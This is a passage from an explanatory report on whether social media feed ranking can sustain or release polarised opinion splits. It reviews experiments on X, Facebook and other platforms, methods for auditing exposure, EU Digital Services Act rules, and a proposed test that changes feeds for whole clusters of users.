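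Whether random posts are a neutral way to release a split depends on how the platform draws them. Suppose the two sides have equal numbers of users, but one side posts twice as often. If the platform drew at random from all posts, it would show twice as many from the more active side. It would represent both sides equally if it first picked a user at random and then one of that user's posts.

The choice between a split and unanimity is less stark if users mostly copy one post at a time. Raising the share of posts from the other community to 12.5% would then halve the difference between the communities every two or three rounds, leaving both opinions present in each. A hidden 0.1% advantage for one opinion would take about 400 rounds to move the overall balance from 50–50 to 60–40, which would give the platform or an outside observer time to notice the drift and correct it. If users weigh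 three posts instead, one opinion could disappear within a few dozen rounds of the split's release.

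## What happened when real feeds were changed?

Researchers have changed real feeds on X, Facebook, Instagram and Reddit and surveyed the people who used them. Turning on X's ranking changed some political opinions, and showing people fewer hostile posts made them slightly warmer towards the opposing party, but several other changes had no measurable effect on attitudes. None of these experiments shows whether changing a feed could release polarised communities, because each altered the feeds of scattered individuals while almost all of their contacts kept the old feed.

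### Turning X's ranking on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between its ranked feed, the default, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment that summer without the company's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They paid active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the ranking on separately from that of turning it off.

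| Outcome (change in percentage points) | Ranking turned on | Ranking turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not hold a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

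No change in the last column is distinguishable from chance. Turning the ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index that combines all the questions about policy and current events. Turning the ranking off moved them 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch detectably changed affective polarisation or the party people identified with.

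The ranked feed contained more conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1% against 14.6%) and slightly more liberal posts (33.0% against 32.0%). News organisations' share of posts was lower in the ranked feed (11.3% against 26.7%), and political activists' share was higher (27.3% against 21.5%).

People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more likely to follow conservative activists, which also changed what their chronological feed would have shown. By the end of the experiment, posts from conservative accounts would have filled about 24% of that feed, compared with 15% for people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one kept following the accounts they already followed. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is why turning the ranking off had so little effect.

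### How far this resembles path dependence

A system is path-dependent if its present state depends on its history as well as on current conditions. The opinion models can be path-dependent for two reasons. Links that users changed earlier can persist after the ranking changes, as in the models of follow suggestions, and users who agree can keep one another from changing their opinions, as in a frozen split.

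The X experiment supports only the first of these. A user's follow list outlasts the setting that shaped it, so she would keep seeing conservative activists even if she copied one post at a time and the network had no frozen states. This explanation does not depend on her contacts' opinions. Opinions also moved in one direction, which looks more like the effect of a tilt than the formation of two camps.

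The two halves of the experiment also involved different people. Users who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were older, better educated and more frequent users of X. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who want more control over their feed might also react differently to it. A direct test of path dependence would turn the ranking on and then off for the same users, and would need to last long enough for them to reconsider whom they follow, which may take more than seven weeks.

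### Does X's ranking hide disagreement?

On X in 2023, ranking increased the share of conservative posts in Democrats' feeds, whereas the similarity filter described earlier assumes that ranking hides posts from the other side. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their ranked feeds. Giving conservative posts about 1.8 times the weight of liberal ones would produce the same change. Among Republicans and independents, the conservative share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%, equivalent to a weight of about 1.08.

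Both groups saw more conservative posts, so tilt describes this ranking better than a similarity filter does. The exception was activists' posts, where the ranking favoured each group's own side, as a similarity filter would.

Turning the ranking off would therefore have reduced the other side's share of what Democrats saw. Even with the ranking on, that share was below the 12.5% at which a split between equal communities dissolves under best-of-three. Democrats' opinions hardly moved despite the extra conservative posts, and most of the shift came from Republicans and independents. The sample was too small to compare the parties reliably, but the pattern does not fit either strong attraction towards distant opinions or strong repulsion from them.

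A feed can show people more of the other side without showing them its best arguments. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They collected the first ten tweets each user would have seen under the platform's ranking and the first ten in chronological order, then asked the user about every tweet. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other side and made readers feel worse about their opponents. Users did not prefer the political tweets it selected.

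The Stanford-led study mentioned earlier, which found that X treats outrage as interest, investigated why such posts rise (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*). In September and October 2024, 715 American users completed a questionnaire about 19 personal values and installed a browser extension that collected their feeds. Posts from the accounts they followed tended to match their values, while posts the ranking promoted tended to conflict with them.

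Replies appear to explain much of the mismatch. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have an outsized influence on the ranking. People often replied to posts that conflicted with their values, and this pattern was stronger among Democrats. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports more broadly that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The evidence is clearer for replies than for likes and reposts, which are much more common.

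The study was observational, so it can't establish that replies caused the mismatch, and it examined values rather than opinions. Its results may also be out of date. In a response on X, the company's former head of product, Nikita Bier, told 404 Media's readers that X had since boosted predicted replies to friends' posts fifteenfold, which he said had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

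For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024 and asked them to install a browser extension. Software identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and for about ten days the extension moved these posts up some users' feeds and down others'. The researchers did not remove any posts, co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University.

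People who saw less hostility felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a thermometer from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers detected no difference between the parties. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain found the causal mechanism convincing but warned against generalising the size of the effect from an election period, when emotions are stronger.

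This experiment reordered posts, but it did not isolate the effect of order, because users are less likely to see a hostile post at all once it moves down. It does show that a ranking can change how people feel about opponents without changing whom they follow.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether such effects extend to other platforms and longer periods. They used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 Americans for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. Participants kept the platforms' usual ranking or received one of five alternatives. Two moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of the parties, and a fourth replaced them with ones likely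 to interest both sides. The fifth added news from 95 outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed.

Together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's average growth of 0.6 points a year in recent decades.

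| Ranking | Change in affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All five combined | −0.027 |
| Added news | −0.044 |
| Favoured constructive posts and moved hostile ones down | −0.042 |

The estimated effects of the other three rankings were also towards less polarisation, but none was statistically significant on its own. The experiment was too small to show which ranking worked best. Participants' general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, while their empathy for opponents, support for partisan violence and knowledge of the news did not measurably change. They also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

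The extension worked only on desktop computers, although most people use social media on their phones, so the true effect of exposure may be larger. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, though Stray and colleagues found no sign that those who dropped out differed from those who stayed. The experiment supports the claim that the effect was still present after months of use, but it did not test what happens after the old ranking returns. The team's own account, Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, goes further and describes the effects of an algorithmic change as "permanent, and potentially compounding".

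### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest earlier experiments took place during the 2020 American election, when Meta worked with academic researchers. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. On both platforms, the change substantially reduced the time users spent there and showed them more political and more untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The chronological feeds did not measurably change polarisation or other political attitudes.

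Another experiment from the project came closer to changing the cross-exposure ratio. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, the researchers cut posts from like-minded sources by a third for more than 23,000 Facebook users. Those users then saw slightly more content from opposing sources and less uncivil language, but again their attitudes did not measurably change. Attitudes also did not measurably change in a third experiment, which removed reshared posts.

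UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) reports on another study from the project, published in July 2026. Removing sources that repeatedly post falsehoods did not measurably shift users' beliefs. Most users had seldom seen such sources, which limits how much removing them could do.

Meta also changed the ranking while the original experiments were running, introducing temporary emergency measures after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues failed to account for these measures, which reduced misinformation in the ranked feeds used for comparison. The finding that chronological feeds contain more untrustworthy content may therefore not hold when they are compared with Facebook's ordinary ranking.

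The dispute is mainly about exposure to misinformation, so it isn't evidence that the ordinary ranking would have changed people's attitudes. But it does mean that the comparison group's feed was not a fixed baseline. The researchers also acknowledged that a few months in 2020 could not reveal the long-term effects of algorithms that had been in use for years (Fortune, 2023). Gauthier and colleagues' result is another reason for caution, because participants who switched to a chronological feed still had the follow lists they had built while using a ranked one.

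### Why scattered experiments can miss a release

Facebook had about 208 million active adult users in the United States, so an experiment on 23,000 of them changed the feeds of roughly one user in 9,000. The two-community model shows how much that fraction matters.

The table uses the earlier example of two large, equal communities that stay split under best-of-three when one post in eleven comes from the other side (r = 0.1). It shows what happens when the feed cuts posts from a user's own community by a given fraction, either for one user (middle column) or for everyone (last column). These are calculations from the earlier equations, not experimental results.

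| Cut in posts from a user's own community | Chance that she holds its opinion if only her feed changes | Share of each community that holds its own opinion if all feeds change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| One fifth | 94.2% | 92.1% |
| One third | 92.9% | The split dissolves |
| One half | 90.0% | The split dissolves |

An experiment that changed the feeds of scattered individuals would show the steady, modest effect in the middle column but would not reveal the threshold between one fifth and one third. When only one user's feed changes, the people she sees keep their opinions, and most of them still belong to her community. When all feeds change, each user who switches makes others more likely to switch too.

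If the platform made the one-third cut for a random selection of users in both communities, the split would dissolve only once the selection included about 86% of them. A larger sample of scattered individuals would measure the middle column more precisely, but it would not reveal what happens in the last one. (The real cut on Facebook was also weaker than the one in the table, because posts from politically neutral sources took up some of the space.)

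A null result for individuals is equally hard to interpret. Under the full majority rule, a user keeps her opinion until more than half of what she sees opposes her. The one-third cut would then have no effect on her, whether the platform applied it to one person or to everyone. The model therefore predicts a null result for a deeply frozen split, but we would also expect one if feeds had no influence on opinions.

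Stray and colleagues say their design cannot estimate the effects of changing every user's feed, but they expect these to be larger. They cite evidence that people who become less polarised share less polarising material. The models support this expectation when influence pulls opinions together, but they don't establish how much larger the effect would be. Below the threshold in the example above, the effect on the population is roughly two to three times the effect on an individual, but just beyond it the whole split collapses.

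### When a platform changes everyone's feed

In January 2018, Facebook changed the feed ranking for all its users. It began to give more weight to comments, shares and reactions, and to posts from friends and family, to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions".

Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, used regular Italian opinion polls to compare respondents who used the internet to form political opinions with those who did not, before and after the ranking update. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any extra change among internet users reflects the new ranking. After the update, internet users became more likely to place themselves on the left, the right or the extremes instead of in the centre, centre-left or centre-right. The increase was one eleventh of a standard deviation, or at most about 4.5 percentage points for a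 yes-or-no measure like this. Surveys from Italy and the United States also pointed to an increase in affective polarisation.

This evidence covers a whole population, but it is weaker evidence that the ranking change caused the effect. The Italian polls did not measure Facebook use, so Germano and colleagues used internet use as a proxy. Italy also held a general election in March 2018, and people who follow politics online may have reacted differently to the campaign for reasons unrelated to the ranking. In support of their interpretation, Germano and colleagues note that the effect on ideology may have taken time to appear, which would help explain why short experiments on individuals miss it.

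Shaw (2025), in *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, examined the same update with Facebook's own data on news links from 2017 to 2019. When a user shared a link, it became more likely to appear in other users' feeds. Shaw measured how much larger this increase was for politically similar users than for dissimilar ones. This measure rose by 117% around the time of the update, which indicates that exposure on the platform became more segregated within months, though the figure doesn't convert directly into a value of r.

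Users also became more likely to share news from outlets on their own side, even after accounting for what they had seen. Shaw's explanation is that when more of a user's audience agrees with her, she can expect more approval and less criticism for sharing a partisan article. A network can therefore come to look more polarised without anyone's private opinion changing. The data cannot show whether opinions did change, because Facebook assigned each user a political leaning that stayed the same throughout.

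Other platform-wide changes may offer further evidence. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) attributes a decline in news visibility to changes in Facebook's ranking, but it concerns what people saw, not what they came to think. Australia's government is moving to make chronological feeds the default, and *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) suggests other countries may treat this as a trial. Unlike the 2020 and 2023 experiments, a national default would also change the feeds of people's contacts. It would leave existing follow lists in place, however, so the influence of earlier ranking would remain.

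### Ranking also changes what people post

Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking also changes the supply of posts, which the comparison of feeds so far has taken as given. People who post learn which messages the ranking rewards, and over time the range of posts available to everyone changes. Ranking could therefore do serious harm to what Clementson calls the information ecosystem even if its effects on individual readers' beliefs are small or mixed.

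An experiment on individuals cannot detect this effect, because both groups draw on the same supply of posts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of political posts would be hostile if no platform ranked by engagement, but people have learned to write more hostile ones and the share is now 30%. A chronological feed then shows 30% hostile posts and a ranked feed might show 40%, so an experiment comparing the two finds a difference of 10 percentage points. If the platform dropped the ranking for everyone and people gradually returned to their old habits, the share in their feeds would fall by 20 points, from 40% to 20%.

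Clementson's commentary reports no new experiment, but events after Facebook's 2018 update fit its argument. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained in an email to Facebook that the update rewarded divisive material while BuzzFeed's videos and articles about animals or self-care struggled to spread. According to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*, Peretti said that staff felt "pressure to make bad content". Political parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India told Facebook's researchers that the update had forced them to be more negative to attract engagement.

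Publishers and parties had reason to blame Facebook for their difficulties or their tone, so these accounts are suggestive at best. Data on posts alone do not establish the cause either. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study that found a shift in engagement towards Republican groups' posts in late 2018, even though Democratic groups posted more often. The researchers said they could not explain the shift without access to the algorithm.

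In the opinion model, a user's post states her opinion, so ranking affects only who sees it. If people also write posts that will rank well, a user with a moderate view may post an extreme one, and her followers will respond to the post rather than her actual view. Changing the ranking could then have a delayed effect as people adjust what they write. This adjustment might strengthen a release or undo it, depending on which posts the new ranking promotes.

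### Which predictions do these studies test?

The experiments test the early steps of the theory better than the later ones. They confirm that ranking changes the mix of opinions users see, and the X experiment shows that it can also change whom they follow. The X experiment also supports the prediction that a tilt in the feed can move opinions in the same direction, at least for some users. The evidence on attraction is less complete. The clearest movement was among people already receptive to conservative messages, but a split depends on how people respond to opponents.

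No experiment has tested the thresholds for releasing a split. Doing so would require changing r for most members of two connected communities and tracking opinions in both. The thresholds depend on how many posts users weigh before they change their minds, which the studies do not establish. Predictions about how long a metastable split lasts, and which opinion wins when it ends, are also untested.

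Much of the best evidence is about warmth towards the other party, which the two-opinion model leaves out. Piccardi et al. and Stray et al. changed this warmth mainly by changing the tone and type of posts. Turning on X's ranking changed opinions but had no detectable effect on affective polarisation.

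## What could an audit of ranking and exposure establish?

An audit can establish what a feed shows people and how far that differs from what it could have shown them. Whether a split will last also depends on how users respond, which exposure records do not show. But several quantities in the opinion models have direct counterparts in platform data, and European law lets regulators and some researchers request that data.

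### Turning parameters into measurements

| Quantity in the model | What an auditor would measure |
|---|---|
| Share of posts from the other community | Posts by members of the other community, as a share of the posts on an issue that reach users' screens |
| Similarity filter b | Disagreeing posts shown, compared with disagreeing posts available |
| Agreeing posts seen together | Length of unbroken runs of agreeing posts on one issue |
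| Share of random posts | Posts the platform selected without using the user's history |
| Tilt | One side's share of posts shown, compared with its share of posts available, in both communities |
| Similarity of suggested accounts | Share of suggested accounts that agree with the user, compared with the share among all accounts the platform could have suggested |
| Timing of notifications | When notifications arrive, what they are about and how soon the user returns |

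Most of these measurements require the auditor to sort users and posts into two sides, and small sorting errors can change the conclusion. Suppose 10% of the posts on an issue come from the other community, and a classifier puts 5% of posts on the wrong side. The measured share will be 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14%. Under best-of-three, the threshold for releasing a split is 12.5%, so the true share is below it but the measured share is above it. The auditor can estimate the error rate by checking a sample of posts by hand, then correct the measured share.

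To estimate b, the auditor needs the ratio of disagreeing to agreeing posts both in the available pool and on the screen:

b = 1 − (ratio shown / ratio available).

If the pool holds 100 disagreeing posts and 300 agreeing ones, and the feed shows 5 and 45, then b = 1 − (1/9)/(1/3) ≈ 0.67. The value of b depends on which posts count as the pool. Posts from followed accounts are the easiest to list, but a platform may also filter when it chooses which strangers' posts to consider.

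Tilt and the similarity filter both change the mix of posts, so the auditor must compare the two communities to separate them. Let w₁ be the factor by which the ranking raises the ratio of +1 posts to −1 posts in the +1 community's feeds, and w₂ the same factor in the −1 community's feeds. Then

tilt = √(w₁w₂) and b = 1 − √(w₂/w₁).

In the 2023 experiment on X, ranking multiplied the weight of conservative posts by about 1.08 for Republicans and independents and 1.8 for Democrats. That gives a tilt of about 1.4 towards conservative posts. Apart from this tilt, the ranking slightly favoured posts from the opposing side (b ≈ −0.3). These figures are rough because independents are not a conservative community and the chronological feed only approximates the pool.

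An audit that counts runs of agreeing posts needs to compare them with chance. If 80% of the posts on an issue agree with a user and their order is random, three posts in a row will all agree with her 51% of the time. A higher rate would mean that the feed groups agreeing posts together, but it would not show how many of them the user weighs before changing her mind.

For random posts and account suggestions, the auditor needs the platform's own record of why it selected each item. Notifications are easier to log on a user's phone, but people who receive more of them probably differ in other ways from those who receive fewer, so the platform would have to withhold some at random to test whether notifications change how often people reconsider their opinions. The auditor should also check whether people who disagree with their community return more often than those who agree with it, since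 this difference can sustain a split even when users copy one post at a time.

### Ways to collect the data

| Method | Cost | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts run by a script | Low | No real friends, history or opinions |
| Feeds donated by users | Moderate: recruitment, consent and privacy protection | Volunteers may be unusual; the pool of unshown posts is missing |
| Reranking in the user's browser | High: software, servers and repeated surveys | Phone apps; most of the pool; the effect of changing everyone's feed |
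| Platform data | Low per user, but slow to obtain | Private opinions; anything the platform does not record or disclose |

Test accounts can collect a lot of data with little effort. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) describes accounts that logged in twice a day from 2 to 25 November 2022 and saved the first 50 tweets of both the ranked and the chronological feed, which gives up to 4,800 tweets per account. This method is well suited to measuring tilt, meaning how much a ranking favours one party. Before Germany's 2025 election, politicians of the far-right AfD wrote 15.2% of politicians' posts but accounted for 37.9% of those in the ranked feed, according to *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025). The ranking therefore gave an AfD post about 3.4 times the weight of another politician's post. AfD posts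 also tended to attract more likes and retweets, so a formula that rewards engagement could produce this tilt without considering party.

Browser extensions record what real people receive. Stray and colleagues used one that intercepted the top 30 to 50 items each platform sent and passed them to a research server for reordering. The extension collected 196 million items, but only 55% of the 17,095 people who installed it met the conditions for the final sample. X's ranking starts from about 1,700 candidate posts, so such an extension captures less than 3% of them and cannot measure b directly.

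Published code is another source of evidence about the pool. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) started from the finished feed and traced back through the code that X published in 2025, about 615,000 lines. They found 13 points where the running system depends on something X did not publish. All 30 ranking weights are set to zero in the release, and the real values are kept elsewhere. By default, the code multiplies scores by 0.75 for replies and for posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, but X can override both settings. The code therefore shows which mechanisms exist but not how strongly they act, and outsiders cannot confirm that X runs this code.

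The release shows that X's language model can label posts as left, right or neutral, though nothing in the release uses the labels for ranking. The system can also log how many posts with each label it served to each viewer, which would be very useful to an auditor. Logging is off by default, but if X has turned it on, the company already has much of the data needed to estimate cross-exposure. Bekavac and Mayer point out that such labels come close to the sensitive personal data that European privacy law protects, so an audit would also create a privacy risk.

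### What exposure records leave open

Even an exact measurement of cross-exposure would not show how many posts users weigh or whether distant opinions attract or repel them, so it could not settle whether a split will last.

The records also can't establish why the communities separated. Starnini and colleagues describe models in which echo chambers emerge from individual biases without any technological filter. A low share of opposing posts may reflect whom people chose to follow or block.

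It is hard to tell a frozen split from a slow one by how long it has lasted. Because the wait for release is memoryless at low noise, a metastable split survives t years with probability e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average wait. If one pair of communities has stayed split for ten years, we can rule out only average waits shorter than about 3.3 years at 95% confidence. Watching many separate but similar pairs would help more than watching one pair for longer.

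Tracking individuals provides better evidence. Achitouv, Chavalarias and Fournier-S'niehotta (2026), in *D-MODD*, used 57 million tweets about climate change from 2022 to place 691,993 users on a scale, with one camp near +2 and the other near −2, and measured how their positions changed from week to week. Users who drifted away from their camp tended to return, and those near the middle fluctuated most. A model with both patterns closely reproduced the weekly changes, though the researchers had calibrated it on those same changes.

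Individual positions kept moving, so this was not strictly a frozen state. We would expect a pull towards two camps in a metastable split, but private convictions could produce it too. The positions also came from retweeting patterns, so a user may appear to change her opinion when she has only changed whom she retweets. We cannot tell from a year of such data whether the split would survive a different feed.

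### How well do opinion models fit real data?

Researchers have tried to infer the missing parameters by fitting models to data. *The drivers of online polarization* (Valensise, Cinelli and Quattrociocchi, 2022) simulates a feed that shows users only opinions within a certain distance of their own, can push them towards extremes, and strengthens links between people who interact. It runs the simulation with 900 combinations of settings and compares the resulting opinions, both users' own and those of the people around them, with data from Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab.

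Valensise and colleagues' model reproduced the extreme division among Facebook users who discussed vaccines, which one of two rival models could not. But no model fitted all four platforms well. Many different settings fitted a given platform almost equally well, so the researchers described each platform by the best-fitting 5% of settings, or 45 combinations. The best fits for Facebook involved strong algorithmic filtering, but users who chose to ignore opinions far from their own could produce the same pattern in a single snapshot.

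The voter rule appears to have predicted individual opinions well in one study. Vendeville (2025), in *Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations*, applied it to Twitter accounts active before France's 2017 presidential election. In the model, official party accounts never changed opinion, and every other account copied accounts in proportion to how often it had retweeted them. The opinion the model rated most likely for a user matched the party that user supported in 92.5% of cases.

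Much of this accuracy comes from the retweets themselves. Among users who had retweeted party accounts directly, the model was correct 96.2% of the time, compared with 95.1% for choosing the party they retweeted most. When Vendeville used mentions instead of retweets, the model correctly identified only 2% of far-right supporters. The test concerned the model's long-run average, so it did not show that people change their opinions by copying.

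Predicting change is harder. Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, fitted four models to earlier rounds of the European Social Survey and used them to predict later ones. They scored each model by

V = 1 − (model's error / error from assuming no change).

A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction no better than assuming that opinions stay the same scores 0. On six questions where opinion had visibly shifted, such as British attitudes to immigration, scores clustered around zero. Fitting made most models "freeze", for example by having people ignore almost everyone else's opinion. The method had usually recovered the right behaviour from simulated data when opinions moved enough, so the failure on real data is evidence against the models. However, none of the four models used the majority rule, and the surveys contained no information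 about feeds or contacts.

Even a correct model may have parameters that cannot be estimated accurately from data. In *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model*, Borile, Lenti and colleagues (2025) studied two parameters: how distant an opinion can be and still influence someone, and how far people move when it does. They assumed that researchers knew everyone's starting opinion and observed every attempted interaction. With more data, the estimate of the maximum distance became accurate, but the estimate of how far people move stayed too high. When they estimated both together, several pairs of values could each appear to fit better than any nearby pair.

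*Likelihood-Based Methods Improve Parameter Estimation in Opinion Dynamics Models* (2023) notes that researchers can observe only "positive" interactions, such as likes and retweets. A user who reads a post and remains unconvinced may therefore leave no trace in platform data.

An audit of an unchanged feed probably could not estimate k in the best-of-k rule, but an experiment that varied exposure could. Suppose 60% of the posts users see oppose their opinion, and 32.4% of users switch. They might follow the majority of three posts but skip half their updates, or copy one post and skip 46% of their updates. The switching rates under these explanations differ only if exposure changes. At 30% opposition, 10.8% of users would switch under the first and 16.2% under the second.

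### The law in December 2026

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) contains the most relevant audit rules. Its strictest duties apply to "very large" platforms, which have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 27 | Platforms must explain their main ranking criteria in plain language and give users control over the options available |
| 34 and 35 | Very large platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to civic discourse and elections; the design of their ranking counts as a factor |
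| 37 | Very large platforms must undergo an independent audit every year |
| 38 | Very large platforms must offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling |
| 40 | Regulators can demand explanations of the ranking, and approved researchers can request non-public data |

A feed without profiling does not necessarily show more of the other side, as Democrats' chronological feeds on X illustrate. Article 38 lets users choose such a feed but does not set a level of cross-exposure.

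The detailed rules for Article 40 took effect on 29 October 2025 (UKE, *Delegated Act on Data Access for Researchers Enters into Force*, 2025). To qualify, researchers must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks or measures against them, and publish their results free of charge (European Commission, 2025). They must also check first whether public data would be enough (Coimisiún na Meán, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*). A study of frozen splits would probably have to present polarisation as a risk to civic discourse. Going by Bekavac and Mayer's list of gaps, researchers could ask X for its real ranking weights, the definitions of its political labels and the logs of posts served.

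Recent enforcement has moved closer to ranking but has not addressed polarisation. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its paid checkmark, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports a July finding against Facebook and Instagram over addictive design, including notifications and personalised recommendations. On 6 November 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok because its feed recommends more and more of whatever a user interacts with. This behaviour resembles a similarity filter, but the harm described in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* is to mental health.

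Other rules overlap only partly with the DSA. Franck and Peitz (2026) explain in *Recommendation Power* that the EU's Digital Markets Act limits how the largest platforms may rank, but does not regulate their power to steer users as such. China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, which took effect in March 2022, require platforms to let users turn off personalised recommendations. Australia's planned chronological default would go further by changing what most users see.

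### Have official audits examined ranking?

In the first audits under Article 37, auditors mostly checked whether ranking controls existed. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the public 2024 reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. In the nearly identical reports on Facebook and Instagram, the auditors confirmed that users could find and change their feed options.

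YouTube's auditors came closest to examining ranking. They compared recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the options had an effect, but did not report its size. TikTok's auditor, KPMG, wrote that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to the recommendation systems. Solarova and colleagues describe no test of the mix of political opinions in users' feeds or of how the order of posts affected users. The confidential versions of the audits may contain more, and later audits may be more thorough.

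Solarova and colleagues also found that auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence reached negative conclusions, while others reached positive ones on hardly stronger evidence. Relying on the platforms' own explanations would not solve this. In one study they cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for showing certain accounts 34% of their videos, although those accounts had never commented.

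### Does the theory justify an audit?

The case for auditing feeds as a means against polarisation has four premises:

1. Feeds determine which opinions people see.
2. What people see determines whether a split lasts.
3. The change from a lasting split to release is sharp.
4. An audit can tell which side of that change a platform is on.

Good evidence supports a weaker version of the first premise, that ranking is one cause of exposure alongside users' own choices. Experiments have shown that ranking changes the mix of opinions users see, and before the German election only 20% of posts in X's ranked feed came from accounts the user followed.

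The second premise is the weakest because the outcome also depends on how many posts users weigh, whether those posts draw users' opinions closer or push them away, and how firmly users hold their private convictions. No experiment has measured all three among members of two opposed communities.

The models support the third premise only under certain assumptions. If half the users weigh three posts and half copy one, the stability calculation still gives an abrupt release, but at 7.1% of posts from the other side instead of 12.5%. If everyone weighs three posts but more than a third of each community never abandons its own side's opinion, the abrupt release disappears, and more contact reduces the division gradually. This is because a small shift in exposure changes the opinions of the remaining members by at most 1.5 times as much, and they make up less than two-thirds of the community,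 so the overall change is smaller than the original shift and can't feed on itself. On issues where many people have firm convictions, there may therefore be no threshold for an audit to find.

For the fourth premise, an audit with platform data could measure exposure well, but the threshold to compare it with might be 7%, 12.5% or 18%, or might not exist. The audit could identify extreme cases with more confidence. If only 1% of posts came from the other side, a split could last under best-of-three or any larger sample, but not if users copied one post at a time. An audit could also detect a change, such as a redesign that halved cross-exposure.

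The theory gives auditors a reason to measure exposure as a possible risk, but it is not enough to certify that a feed has frozen its users' opinions. Tilt is worth measuring even if the theory of frozen splits is wrong, because people have reason to care whether a platform favours one side.

### Detecting a problem and ordering a remedy

Ordering a platform to change its ranking requires stronger evidence than auditing it. A false alarm in an audit wastes regulators' and researchers' time, but a mandated change based on a wrong assumption about influence could deepen a split across the whole platform or help one side win.

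If regulators set a numerical target, such as requiring 15% of political posts to come from the other side, a platform that ranks by engagement could comply by showing users their opponents' most irritating posts. That would raise the share but make the posts less likely to persuade anyone. A regulator could instead require the platform to publish its exposure figures, investigate sudden changes and test a proposed remedy before adopting it everywhere. None of the DSA articles in the table prescribes a particular ranking.

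### A test with whole clusters of users

A decisive test would have to change the feed for connected groups of users instead of scattered individuals. The platform would first find clusters, such as the users of one region or language, that each contain two opposed communities and whose members mostly see posts from within the cluster. It would then switch some clusters from the usual ranking to one that shows users more posts from the opposing community, and later switch them back.

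| If the split lasts because... | Usual ranking off | Usual ranking on again |
|---|---|---|
| users keep one another's opinions in place, and the new ranking passes the threshold | The communities converge | They stay together |
| the feed influences opinions, but nothing locks them in | The communities move closer | They move apart again |
| users have firm private convictions | Little change | Little change |
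| opposing posts repel users | The communities move further apart | They may or may not return |

The final phase distinguishes lock-in from ordinary influence. Under best-of-three, for example, two communities that each get one post in eleven from the other can stay either split or united. Once a temporary change has united them, restoring the old ranking would not divide them again.

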